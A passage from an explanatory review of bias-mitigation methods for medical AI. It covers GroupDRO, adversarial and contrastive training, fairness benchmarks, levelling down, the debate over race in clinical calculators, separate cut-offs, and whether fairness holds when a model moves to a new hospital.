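1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Calculate each group's average loss on a small batch of patients.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
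4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeat with the next batch.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.6, each starts with a weight of 0.5, and the step size is 1. After one step, the weights become 0.5 × e^0.3 = 0.67 and 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.91, which are rescaled to sum to 1, giving 0.43 and 0.57. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the second group would have 95% of the weight.

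GroupDRO can fail when a large network memorises the training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the method has no worst group to prioritise, although the network may still do badly on new images from some groups. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. With ordinary settings, accuracy in the worst group was 41% under both standard training and GroupDRO. With a strong penalty that prevented memorising, worst-group accuracy was 38% under standard training and 87% under GroupDRO, and average accuracy was 96% and 94% respectively.

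Those groups combined sex with hair colour, so blond men were the people for whom the shortcut "men have dark hair" failed. Groups based on race or age alone don't isolate a shortcut like this. GroupDRO also helps only if training can reduce the worst group's loss. If that loss is high because the images contain less information or the labels contain more errors, GroupDRO keeps giving more weight to patients about whom the model can learn nothing more. In the study of rare chest X-ray findings, Pham and colleagues found that models trained with GroupDRO alone still missed those findings in particular groups.

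Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, also train on the worst-off group, but they use a loss based on ranking. For each group, they calculate how often the model scores an ill member above a healthy patient from the whole dataset. They pick the group with the lowest figure and apply this loss to every such pair:

loss = max(0, healthy patient's score − ill patient's score + margin)

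With a margin of 0.1, an ill patient with a score of 0.60 and a healthy patient with a score of 0.55 give a loss of 0.05, which falls to zero if the healthy patient's score is 0.40. Because the healthy patients come from every group, the measure can detect a group whose scores are too low overall.

The team tested the method on two chest X-ray tasks and two eye diseases. The difference in performance between the best and worst groups shrank in 15 of 17 comparisons, by more than 35% in 12 of them. AUC usually changed by about 1% or less, but it fell by up to 2.5% in the COVID-19 task. The racial gap in MIMIC-CXR, one of the two exceptions, grew by 32%. The team did not check calibration.

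### Adversarial training: hiding the patient's group

Adversarial training is meant for models that infer race, age or sex and rely on it. The developer attaches a second classifier to the disease model's internal features and trains it to predict the patient's group. At the same time, training adjusts the main network to make that prediction fail. The main network minimises

disease loss − λ × group classifier's loss

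where λ sets how much hiding the group matters compared with predicting the disease. A gradient reversal layer lets both parts train together. Normally, training sends a correction (the gradient) back through the network to reduce the loss. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but on the way back it reverses the group classifier's correction and multiplies it by λ.

In the example below, a group classifier that can only guess between two equal groups has a loss of 0.69.

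| | Disease loss | Group classifier's loss | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that reveal the group | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Features that hide the group | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

When λ is 0.1, revealing the group gives the lower total loss, so training keeps the information. Raising λ to 0.4 makes the total lower when the group is hidden, so training removes the information even though the model becomes worse at predicting disease.

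This basic form causes problems when a disease is more common in one group. If prevalence is 30% in one group and 10% in another of equal size, three quarters of the patients a perfect model flags belong to the first group. The model's output therefore carries information about a patient's group, and training penalises correct predictions. In effect, the method pushes the model towards demographic parity.

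The label-conditional form avoids this by also giving the group classifier the recorded diagnosis. A perfect model's output is the same for ill patients in both groups, so it doesn't help the classifier identify a patient's group once the diagnosis is known. If the method succeeds, ill patients' scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so do healthy patients' scores, which satisfies equalised odds at every cut-off. But when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model with this property can't be calibrated in both. The method also treats the recorded diagnoses as correct, so if doctors miss more illness in one group, it equalises error rates measured against the records rather than against actual illness.

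Parikh and Feragen (2026), in *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT*, used gradient reversal to train a model that sorts scans into healthy, COVID-19 and two types of lung cancer. They also oversampled scans from women with squamous cell carcinoma, because only 18 of the 889 scans came from this group, compared with 91 from men with the same cancer. Across five splits of the data, the average F1 score was 0.69 for women and 0.68 for men.

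Parikh and Feragen credit gradient reversal with closing the gap between men and women, but they give no scores for the same model without it, so its contribution is unclear. Average scores for men and women were close, but scores within the individual splits differed by 3 to 14 points, with women scoring higher in three splits and men in two. The average F1 for squamous cell carcinoma was only 0.37, and Parikh and Feragen accept that oversampling can't make up for having so few women with the disease.

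Other results for adversarial training are mixed. Alluhaibi describes CLEAR-AI, a chest X-ray method that uses several group classifiers at once. It reduced gaps in sensitivity and false positives without a measurable loss of accuracy. But *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) tested gradient reversal and a penalty for violating equalised odds, separately and together, and found that they did not improve every fairness measure. It also warns against assuming that a model that ignores demographics is fair, because age or sex can carry medical information.

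### Decorrelation and contrastive learning

Decorrelation is also meant to separate disease information from demographic information, but without an adversary. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) combines it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some pairs of images similar features and other pairs different ones.

1. **Split the features.** One network processes the X-ray and produces two sets of features. Training uses one set to predict disease and the other to predict age, sex and ethnicity.
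2. **Decorrelate them.** A penalty applies whenever the disease features rise and fall with the demographic ones. The team calculates it separately for ill and healthy patients, so real differences in prevalence do not count against the model. A second penalty applies if patients with similar demographic features also tend to have similar disease features.
3. **Compare pairs of patients.** Training pulls together the disease features of patients with the same diagnosis and pushes apart those of patients with different ones. A same-diagnosis pair that differs in age, sex and ethnicity counts twice as much as an otherwise similar pair that differs in none.
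4. **Allow for variety.** The network learns three typical patterns for each diagnosis, and pairs that share a pattern count more. This reduces the pressure to make every case of a disease look alike.
5. **Discard the demographic part.** The finished model uses only the disease features.

The team tested four labels on 34,809 CheXpert images, split into eight groups by age, sex and ethnicity. The table gives averages across the labels.

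| Method | AUC | Equalised-odds gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.8% | 15.41% | 5.95% |
| Resampling | 83.1% | 14.30% | 5.78% |
| GroupDRO | 82.1% | 12.43% | 5.42% |
| Adversarial training | 81.8% | 15.73% | 5.56% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 83.4% | 10.86% | 5.01% |

The new method cut the equalised-odds gap by 30% and lowered AUC by less than half a point. Both of its parts, contrastive learning and decorrelation, seem necessary. The gap was 14.28% without contrastive learning and 17.72% without decorrelation, the latter worse than with standard training. The features still contained much of the demographic information, since a separate classifier predicted sex correctly for 82.5% of images, compared with 86.2% after standard training.

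These are promising results from a single hospital's images. But Sun and colleagues give no uncertainty range for the gaps and don't report results for each of the eight groups, so readers can't tell whether the worst-off group improved or the best-off group got worse.

### Why the results can't simply be added up

Studies of a single method usually report success. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) found eight studies that had tried to reduce racial bias, and all eight had succeeded by their own measures. However, the two that tried adversarial training or a similar change to the training objective found it ineffective, and other methods did better.

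One would normally combine such studies to estimate how well each method works. Alluhaibi looked for studies to combine among 87 publications from 2019 to 2026 and examined five closely. They had measured different things:

- the false-positive rate of the "no finding" label
- gaps in sensitivity
- a racial difference in missed disease
- gaps in missed disease at a chosen cut-off, with statistical tests comparing the model with radiologists
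- accuracy on data with deliberately added bias

Alluhaibi did not calculate a combined effect because the results have no common scale. An AUC gap that falls from 0.06 to 0.05 can't be meaningfully averaged with a gap in missed disease that falls from 8 points to 2. Converting both to percentage reductions would not help, because the two gaps describe different errors and depend on different cut-offs, diseases and groups.

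Many of the publications also left out basic information. Only 36% gave the cut-off and explained how the researchers chose it, 44% reported the uncertainty in each group's results, and 25% reported both a method's benefit and its loss of accuracy for the same patients.

### What happens when researchers test many methods together

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) is a benchmark that tests many methods on the same data with the same measures. It compared standard training with ten other methods on ten collections of medical images, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, using more than 7,000 trained models. The other methods included resampling, GroupDRO and several forms of adversarial training. None was significantly better than standard training on overall AUC, the worst group's AUC or the gap between groups.

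SWAD ranked highest for overall and worst-group AUC. It averages many versions of a network saved during training and doesn't use group membership. Its lead over standard training was not statistically significant, and it sometimes widened the gap because the better-served group gained more.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, ran a similar comparison on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Their baseline was balanced training, which resamples the data so that the groups are equal in size. No other method significantly outperformed it on any measure for the worst-off group. Balanced training sometimes outperformed standard training, mainly on AUC.

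Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) reached much the same conclusion in a newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tested 13 alternatives to standard training on seven image collections, two of which contain medical images of skin. They carefully tuned every method, including standard training, because comparison with an untuned baseline makes other methods look better than they are. Many of the alternatives did not reliably outperform standard training.

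Tan and colleagues also sorted the results by how each group fared compared with standard training. The table shows how many of the seven collections had each outcome.

| Method | Both groups better | Worse-off group better, other group worse | Both groups worse | Worse-off group worse, other group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image changes | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive learning | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
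| Adversarial training | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

RandAugment, which randomly rotates, recolours or otherwise alters the training images, performed best, though it was not designed for fairness. Tan and colleagues recommend it for improving both accuracy and fairness, but in their results the accuracy or AUC gap between groups grew slightly in five of the seven collections. Patients would probably still prefer this model, since it was at least as good for the worse-off group in every collection.

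The benchmarks do not rule out small benefits. Several of MEDFAIR's datasets are tiny, including one of 110 brain scans, and its main tests compare AUC, while many of the racial gaps in chest X-rays appear when the same cut-off is used for everyone. The contrastive method in the 2026 benchmark raised the worse-off group's AUC in both skin datasets, from 0.847 to 0.859 and from 0.884 to 0.898. This gives some independent support for the contrastive part of Sun's approach, although the two methods differ. But the evidence so far gives developers no reason to expect any specialised method to beat well-tuned standard or balanced training on a new task.

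Zong and colleagues suggest that these methods may fall short because each targets one cause of bias, such as unequal group sizes or a shortcut, while real datasets have several at once. None of the methods corrects labels that are biased against a group. When a radiologist in Zhang's team reread 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding", the label was right for only 64% of them. It was least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Because GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups on which a model performs worst, it would give more weight to the patients with the least reliable labels.

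Changing how developers choose the final model is simpler and may help more. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall performance. In MEDFAIR, keeping the version with the best AUC for the worst-off group significantly improved that group's result without significantly lowering the overall AUC. This works with standard training and needs group data only for the patients used to choose between versions.

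### Levelling down

Some methods close the gap by making the model worse. The 2026 benchmark includes an example from HAM10000, a collection of skin images, where the task was to identify malignant lesions in younger and older patients. One method, GapReg, adds a penalty to the loss whenever the two groups' results differ.

| | Standard training | GapReg |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, better-served group | 0.89 | 0.86 |
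| AUC, worse-served group | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gap in AUC | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Equalised-odds score (100 is perfect) | 87 | 98 |

The first two rows show that the model became worse at recognising cancer in both groups, although the last two rows alone would make the result look like a success.

Zhang's team found the same pattern in chest X-rays. They tested label-conditional adversarial training and two penalties on differences between the groups' scores, increasing λ for each. When λ was large enough, all three methods achieved equalised odds between racial groups. But AUC fell considerably, calibration worsened, and the only improvements for any group were fewer missed illnesses in exchange for more false alarms, or the reverse. A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies equalised odds perfectly but is useless. Less extreme models still do harm when they are poorly calibrated, because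 doctors often act at a fixed level of risk.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is rarely justifiable, least of all in medicine, where accuracy directly benefits patients. They distinguish it from a real trade-off, in which one group's loss is necessary for another's gain. Suppose a cancer model has a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 80% in another, and each group has 1,000 people with cancer. Levelling the first group down to 80% would close the gap but miss 100 more cancers, without helping anyone in the second group.

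Their alternative is to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group. Requiring a sensitivity of at least 90% would find another 100 cancers in the second group without changing the results for the first. This usually causes more false alarms, possibly many more if the disease is hard to see in that group. But the developer and the hospital can then weigh the known numbers of unnecessary tests and cancers found.

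Equality between groups matters more when patients compete for something scarce. Zong and colleagues suggest judging a diagnostic model by how well it serves the worst-off group, but looking at gaps between groups when a model allocates intensive care beds.

To detect levelling down, researchers need to report each group's results before and after the change, using a well-tuned standard model for comparison. These should include missed illness and false alarms at the cut-off the hospital will use, as well as AUC and calibration. In *FairGen* (2026), for example, a chest X-ray model trained with ordinary synthetic images had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. With synthetic images generated by FairGen, the men's AUC rose to 0.74, so at least part of the narrowing came from better performance for men.

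## Whether a model should be told a patient's race, sex or age

A chest X-ray model can infer a patient's race, sex and age from the image. Most clinical equations are simpler and need someone to enter these details. Few people object to using age or sex, which even the race-free lung equations include, so the dispute is mainly about race. Some doctors and researchers want to remove it from every equation. Others want to keep it, or add it, wherever it makes predictions more accurate for under-served patients.

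### The case for removing race

Those who want to remove race from prediction models argue that it is a social category with no biological basis. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from a US health policy organisation, adds that the usual racial categories match genetic ancestry poorly. On this view, race predicts illness largely because it stands in for racism and its effects. Including race in an equation can then lead doctors to accept those effects as normal, as with the older lung equations.

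The best-known example is kidney disease. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well the kidneys work, and older equations gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a white patient of the same age and sex with the same result. For years, this made Black patients appear healthier and delayed their access to transplants, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025). A 2021 equation leaves race out, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

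Race adjustment can also lead to more treatment. *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes heart-risk equations that gave a 40-year-old Black man who didn't smoke a higher risk than a white man of the same age who did. Doctors use such scores to decide who should take statins, and KFF notes that the adjustment may lead them to prescribe the drugs disproportionately to Black patients. Ghosh and colleagues later found that removing race from cardiovascular risk calculations had no impact, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

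Calculators that use race have been slow to change. In 2025, the trade magazine For The Record cited a study that found 48 clinical calculators with race as a predictor, of which developers had changed only seven. Those seven covered lung function, kidney function, heart risk, anaemia in pregnancy, urinary infections, donor kidneys and vaginal birth after a caesarean. CERCA, a New York City coalition, set out to remove race adjustment from three algorithms, and in its first years it removed it from one of them across seven health systems. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. The number of revised equations doesn't show whether patients got better care.

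### Why two medical societies refused

Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two professional societies have declined to remove race from their risk calculators. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculators predict deaths and complications after heart operations, and the other society's calculator predicts fractures in people with osteoporosis. Both societies declined because the loss of accuracy would fall disproportionately on under-served patients.

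The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020) told a congressional committee in a letter that it includes race when the data show that race improves a model and a causal link is plausible, even if it is not fully understood. When its researchers and a team at Duke University removed race, some models systematically underestimated Black patients' risk of certain complications or death, even when the models included an indicator of low income.

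The society expects two harms from such errors. Surgeons would knowingly give Black patients false risk estimates when asking for their consent, and hospitals that treat many Black patients would look worse than they are. Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 Black patients whose true risk of death is 3%, and an equation without race predicts 2.5%. The hospital would have about 30 deaths against an expected 25, so its death rate would be 20% higher than predicted. The society fears that hospitals would respond by taking fewer Black patients.

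Putting race back into the model raises the expected number of deaths to 30, and the hospital looks average. This adjustment is right if the extra risk comes from the patients' health before the operation. But if worse care caused five of the deaths, the adjustment hides them.

The society also disputes an example that Vyas and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For a low-risk bypass patient, changing the recorded race from white to Black raised the predicted risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. Vyas and colleagues called this an increase of nearly 20% and warned that it could steer Black patients away from surgery. The society replied that the difference is less than one death per 1,000 operations, too small to change any surgeon's mind. That seems right, but such a small difference is also a weak reason to keep race in the model for that patient. The case for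 keeping it is stronger where removing it causes larger errors.

Both sides want better measurements to replace race. In 2020 the society was linking patients' addresses to an index of neighbourhood deprivation and developing a measure of frailty. It promised to drop race or reduce its weight if the data supported this.

### How separate cut-offs work

A hospital can also use group membership after a model has produced its score, by giving each group its own cut-off. This requires no retraining, so it works even with a model bought from a company.

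The method uses ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curves, which plot a model's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the area under the curve. Each group has its own curve. Where two groups' curves cross, the model has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups, but usually at different cut-offs. For example, the curves might cross at a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, which the model reaches at a cut-off of 30% risk in one group and 20% in the other. Using each group's own cut-off then satisfies equalised odds.

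If the two groups' ROC curves don't cross, or cross only at a clinically useless point, no clinically useful pair of fixed cut-offs will give both groups the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. Suppose that, at a false-positive rate of 20%, the model has a sensitivity of 70% in the worse-served group and 85% in the better-served group. To give both groups the worse-served group's rates, the hospital has to choose at random between two cut-offs for each patient in the better-served group.

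| Cut-off in the better-served group | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% |
| Lenient | 100% | 65% |
| Strict for a random three quarters of patients, lenient for the rest | 70% | 20% |

The last row matches the worse-served group. But this is levelling down, because the model now misses 15 of every 100 ill patients in the better-served group whom it could have caught without more false alarms. What happens to anyone whose score is between the two cut-offs also depends on chance.

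If a hospital cares only about missed illness, it can equalise the miss rate across groups without randomising. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that this could create a large gap in overdiagnosis instead.

### Objections to separate cut-offs

Each attribute multiplies the number of cut-offs. MIMIC-CXR records two sexes, five age bands, six racial groups and three types of insurance, which make 180 combinations for each disease.

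Many of those combinations contain very few patients. In the 2021 underdiagnosis study, the set of images used to tune the models contained 37,300 X-rays, but only about 80 would have come from Native American patients. Each of the 30 combinations of sex, age and insurance would then have fewer than three of those X-rays on average, so any cut-off based on them would be close to a guess.

The method also requires knowing which group a patient belongs to, and self-reported race is inconsistent. Someone with one Black and one white parent might qualify for either of two cut-offs. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that between 22% and 43% did not identify with the categories in existing race-specific algorithms, depending on the algorithm.

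Separate cut-offs can also lead to different care for patients with the same risk. In the earlier example, equal error rates would require a cut-off of 69% for younger patients and 50% for older ones. If two patients each had a 60% probability of being healthy, the older one would go home and the younger one would have more tests.

### A lung cancer rule that uses race only in training

A developer can use race while building a model without asking for it in the clinic. Conahan, Robinson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, which develops a rule for choosing which smokers to screen for lung cancer. The current US criteria, from 2021, use only age and smoking history. The new rule adds education, body mass index, lung disease, and personal and family history.

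The team trained the rule on 33,403 current and former smokers from a large American screening trial and tested it on another 34,209. Race affected only how much each person counted in training. The team applied the same cut-off to everyone, chosen to match the specificity of the 2021 criteria.

| | 2021 US criteria | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78.08% | 85.16% |
| Specificity | 56.48% | 56.70% |
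| Average gap in sensitivity between Black and white smokers | 6.7 points | 0.3 points |

The rule's higher sensitivity means it finds more cancers, and it does so without screening more healthy people. But most of the improvement came from using more information about each person. An older risk model, PLCOm2012, ranked patients just as well, with an AUC of 0.788 compared with 0.785.

The racial result is less convincing. In these data, the 2021 criteria were less sensitive for white smokers than for Black smokers, which the team attributes to bias in how the trial collected its data. The new rule narrowed the gap by finding 104 more white smokers with cancer. Judging by the published figures, sensitivity for Black smokers hardly changed, at around 85%. This is a good result for patients, but it doesn't show that the method can help an under-served group.

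The race weights probably had little effect. They correct for differences between groups in how common the outcome is, and lung cancer rates in the training data were similar, at 4.4% of Black smokers and 4.1% of white smokers. The standard formula for this method gives Black smokers with cancer a weight of about 0.93 and everyone else a weight of almost exactly 1. Conahan and colleagues say the method is suitable only when groups don't differ significantly in how common the disease is, although other research has found that lung cancer rates differ between Black and white smokers.

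The remaining gap of 0.3 points is also uncertain. Its range runs from 7 points in one direction to 6.7 in the other, so the true gap could be as large as the one the rule was meant to remove. The training data included only about 85 Black smokers with lung cancer.

### Opioid treatment, with and without race

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without race. The models used 366,825 records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the US to predict who would drop out early. Clinics could use such predictions to offer reminders, counselling or help with transport.

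The table gives results for the most accurate type of model, which combines many small decision trees. A false alarm is a patient the model wrongly predicted would drop out.

| | False alarms, white | False alarms, Black | Dropouts caught, white | Dropouts caught, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included, same cut-off for all | 30% | 57% | 56% | 79% |
| Race removed, same cut-off for all | 32% | 47% | – | – |
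| Separate cut-offs | 37% | 38% | 62% | 62% |

Removing race reduced the gap in false alarms from 27 points to 16. The remaining gap is probably due to other inputs, such as unemployment, that carry some of the same information. The overall AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.689 to 0.688. The team suggests that the model had been using race as a shortcut.

That may be right, but the AUC is a poor test of it. Black patients made up 16% of the records, so a model could underestimate their risk without much effect on the overall AUC. Calibration among Black patients, where the thoracic surgeons found their problem, would be a better test. The outcome, early dropout, was also more common in Black patients' treatments (60%) than in white patients' (53%).

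Separate cut-offs nearly eliminated the gap, but whether they helped Black patients depends on how clinics treat the patients the model flags. If clinics monitor them more closely or view them with suspicion, 19 fewer false alarms per 100 is a clear benefit. If clinics offer them help, the change is harmful, because the model now misses 38% rather than 21% of the Black patients who will drop out, and dropping out raises the risk of relapse and overdose.

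When the same type of model predicted who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, separate cut-offs raised false alarms from 12% to about 37% among white patients and from 27% to 38% among Black patients. Wang and colleagues count this as a worse result for both groups. But the model also correctly identified more of the patients who stayed, 62% instead of 29% among white patients and 63% instead of 53% among Black patients. Both groups' cut-offs had become more lenient, and the clinic would have to decide whether identifying more of the patients who stayed justified the extra false alarms.

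Removing age had opposite effects on the two predictions. Among patients over 55, false alarms for long stays fell from 44% to 28%, but false alarms for dropout rose from 41% to 48%. Perhaps the dropout model had used age to correct for other characteristics that made older patients look likely to drop out. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a group attribute will reduce errors for that group, even if it did so for another prediction with the same patients and type of model.

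### What would change each side's mind

Most people outside medicine seem comfortable with race in clinical calculators. In the 43-country survey, 75% of respondents accepted it, compared with 47% for postcodes, which some developers propose as a substitute. If the doctor explained why race was used, 88% were comfortable with it. But in a small US survey of lung specialists, 64% preferred race-averaged equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. Neither survey shows which equations lead to better health.

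A better test would compare the health of patients at hospitals that switched to a race-free equation with that of patients at similar hospitals that didn't. If more Black patients had heart surgery after the switch and fewer died of heart disease, supporters of keeping race would have to concede that accuracy was the wrong test. An equation can correctly predict the results of unequal care and still help that inequality continue. The thoracic surgeons have not yet conceded this, since their promise to drop race depends on how well the predictions match recorded outcomes.

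If Black patients did better where the equation included race, people who want to remove it would have to concede that information about a social category can protect the people in it. They could still want to replace race with direct measures of deprivation or frailty, but they would have to accept keeping it until those measures worked equally well. Either concession might apply to only one equation, because a higher estimate of kidney function can delay a transplant, while a higher estimate of cardiovascular risk can get someone a statin.

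## Whether a fair model stays fair at a new hospital, and who checks

Developers usually test a model on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but other hospitals have different patients, machines and diagnostic habits. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how the gaps between patient groups change when a model moves to a new hospital.

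The team trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. The models covered four labels ("no finding", fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart) and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or race and sex together). For each combination of label and grouping, the team tried six training methods, with 12 settings for each method and three random seeds for each setting. The methods were standard training, resampling, GroupDRO, two forms of adversarial training, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. The team then tested the models on five other collections: CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and the smaller SIIM.

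### Results at the home hospital

In Boston, models whose features revealed more about a patient's group had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race in predicting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in predicting collapsed lung.

Several methods could close the gaps with little loss of AUC. With standard training, for example, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some models that used GroupDRO or adversarial training closed that gap and had a similar AUC.

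This result looks much better than those of MEDFAIR and Zhang's team, which found that no specialised method reliably beat standard or balanced training. One likely reason is that MEDFAIR mainly compared AUCs, while Yang's team compared error rates at a cut-off. A method can even out those error rates just by shifting one group's scores. Yang's team also highlighted the best of 216 models for each label and grouping, and some of those probably did well by luck.

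For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had lower F1 scores and larger gaps in calibration, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85 depending on the grouping. We would expect the calibration result from the impossibility theorems.

### Results on outside images

The models with the highest AUC in Boston usually had the highest AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, the team correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the outside images.

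| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Positive, 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive, below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid, so the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by race and sex, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Some of the five negative correlations may be chance variation around zero, but even a correlation of zero would mean that a fairness test in Boston did not help predict which models would be fairest at other hospitals.

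The evidence on race is limited, despite the number of models. CheXpert is the only one of the five outside datasets that records race, so the racial results come only from testing models from Boston on data from Stanford.

### Where a new gap comes from

To trace a gap that appears after a move, Yang's team split it into parts. For underdiagnosis in women and men, the formula is:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + change for women − change for men

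The team's example is a "no finding" model transferred in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, the underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Removing the Stanford gap would have made almost no difference to women in Boston.

The formula shows which group the move harmed more, but not why. The two collections are very different, with "No finding" applying to 10% of the Stanford images and 40% of the Boston ones. The team also chose the cut-off separately for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the developer's cut-off could end up with a different gap.

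### Choosing a model that will travel

A developer with data from only one hospital has to choose one model for all the others. Yang's team compared eight rules for making that choice, considering only models whose AUC was close to the best from standard training. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's gap on the outside data exceeded the smallest gap any of the models achieved there, and averaged the difference over 42 combinations of dataset, label and grouping.

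Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the six training methods, the basic form of adversarial training did best. One possible reason is that the link between a group and a disease varies between hospitals, so a model that relies on the group makes new mistakes when the link changes.

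The study probably overstates how certain this is, because its P values, like those in the CheXzero study, are far too small for the amount of data. The rule is also based only on the size of the gap, so it can't detect levelling down.

Another option is to add synthetic images to the training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) did this for tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. The added images made diagnosis more accurate for under-represented groups, especially on data from other sources.

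A related test from 2026 gives less reason to think changing the training data will help. Lotfinia and colleagues trained image networks in several ways and measured the racial gap in false alarms within each hospital, keeping each model's cut-off the same at every hospital. The typical gap was 8.9 points after training on the ordinary mix of patients and 9.6 points after training on equal numbers from each racial group. For networks trained on X-rays paired with written reports, it was 9.2 points when the team deleted words about race, sex and age from the reports, and 10.2 points when it added them. The team did not test Yang's selection rule, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a hospital can't assume a model is fair just because its developer balanced the training data.

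### How many hospitals check

Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers on Yang's study, said in MIT's article about it that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and train their own models when they have enough data.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Most of these hospitals used only tools from sources other than their health record software vendor.

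Nong and colleagues estimated that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), gives a fuller breakdown for hospitals that use such models.

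| Tested for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Only some or a few models | 29% | 17% |
| Any models | 73% | 74% |

Nong's 44% matches the top row, so it seems to leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models. The increase to 57% is progress, but it came from hospitals testing more of their models, while the share that tested any hardly changed. In 2024, another 21% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias. Hospitals reported these figures themselves in a survey, and a "yes" could mean a thorough audit or a quick comparison of men and women.

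Richer hospitals and those in larger systems were more likely to test. Nong's team suggested that others might not for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that testing isn't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Doctors are unlikely to notice that a model performs worse for one group, because they see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a sepsis model from the health record company Epic that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of sepsis cases. A gap of a few points between groups would be even easier to miss.

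A local audit can be fairly simple. UC Davis Health in California built a model to predict which patients would need emergency care or an unplanned hospital stay within 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the team made predictions from one year's records, waited another year, and compared them with actual visits by race, gender and neighbourhood deprivation.

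### Finding groups that nobody named

Such an audit covers only the groups someone thought to list. Neher and Wolfson developed the unfairness tree, a method that searches for other groups.

Suppose a model correctly predicts a total of 100 deaths, but patients under 75 account for 60 of the predicted deaths and only 45 of the actual ones. The model overestimates risk for younger patients and underestimates it for older ones, which is the kind of mismatch the method is meant to find.

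1. Take one characteristic, such as age, and line the patients up from lowest to highest. Add up predicted and actual deaths along the line, each as a share of its total, and record the largest difference between the two shares. In the example it is at least 15 points.
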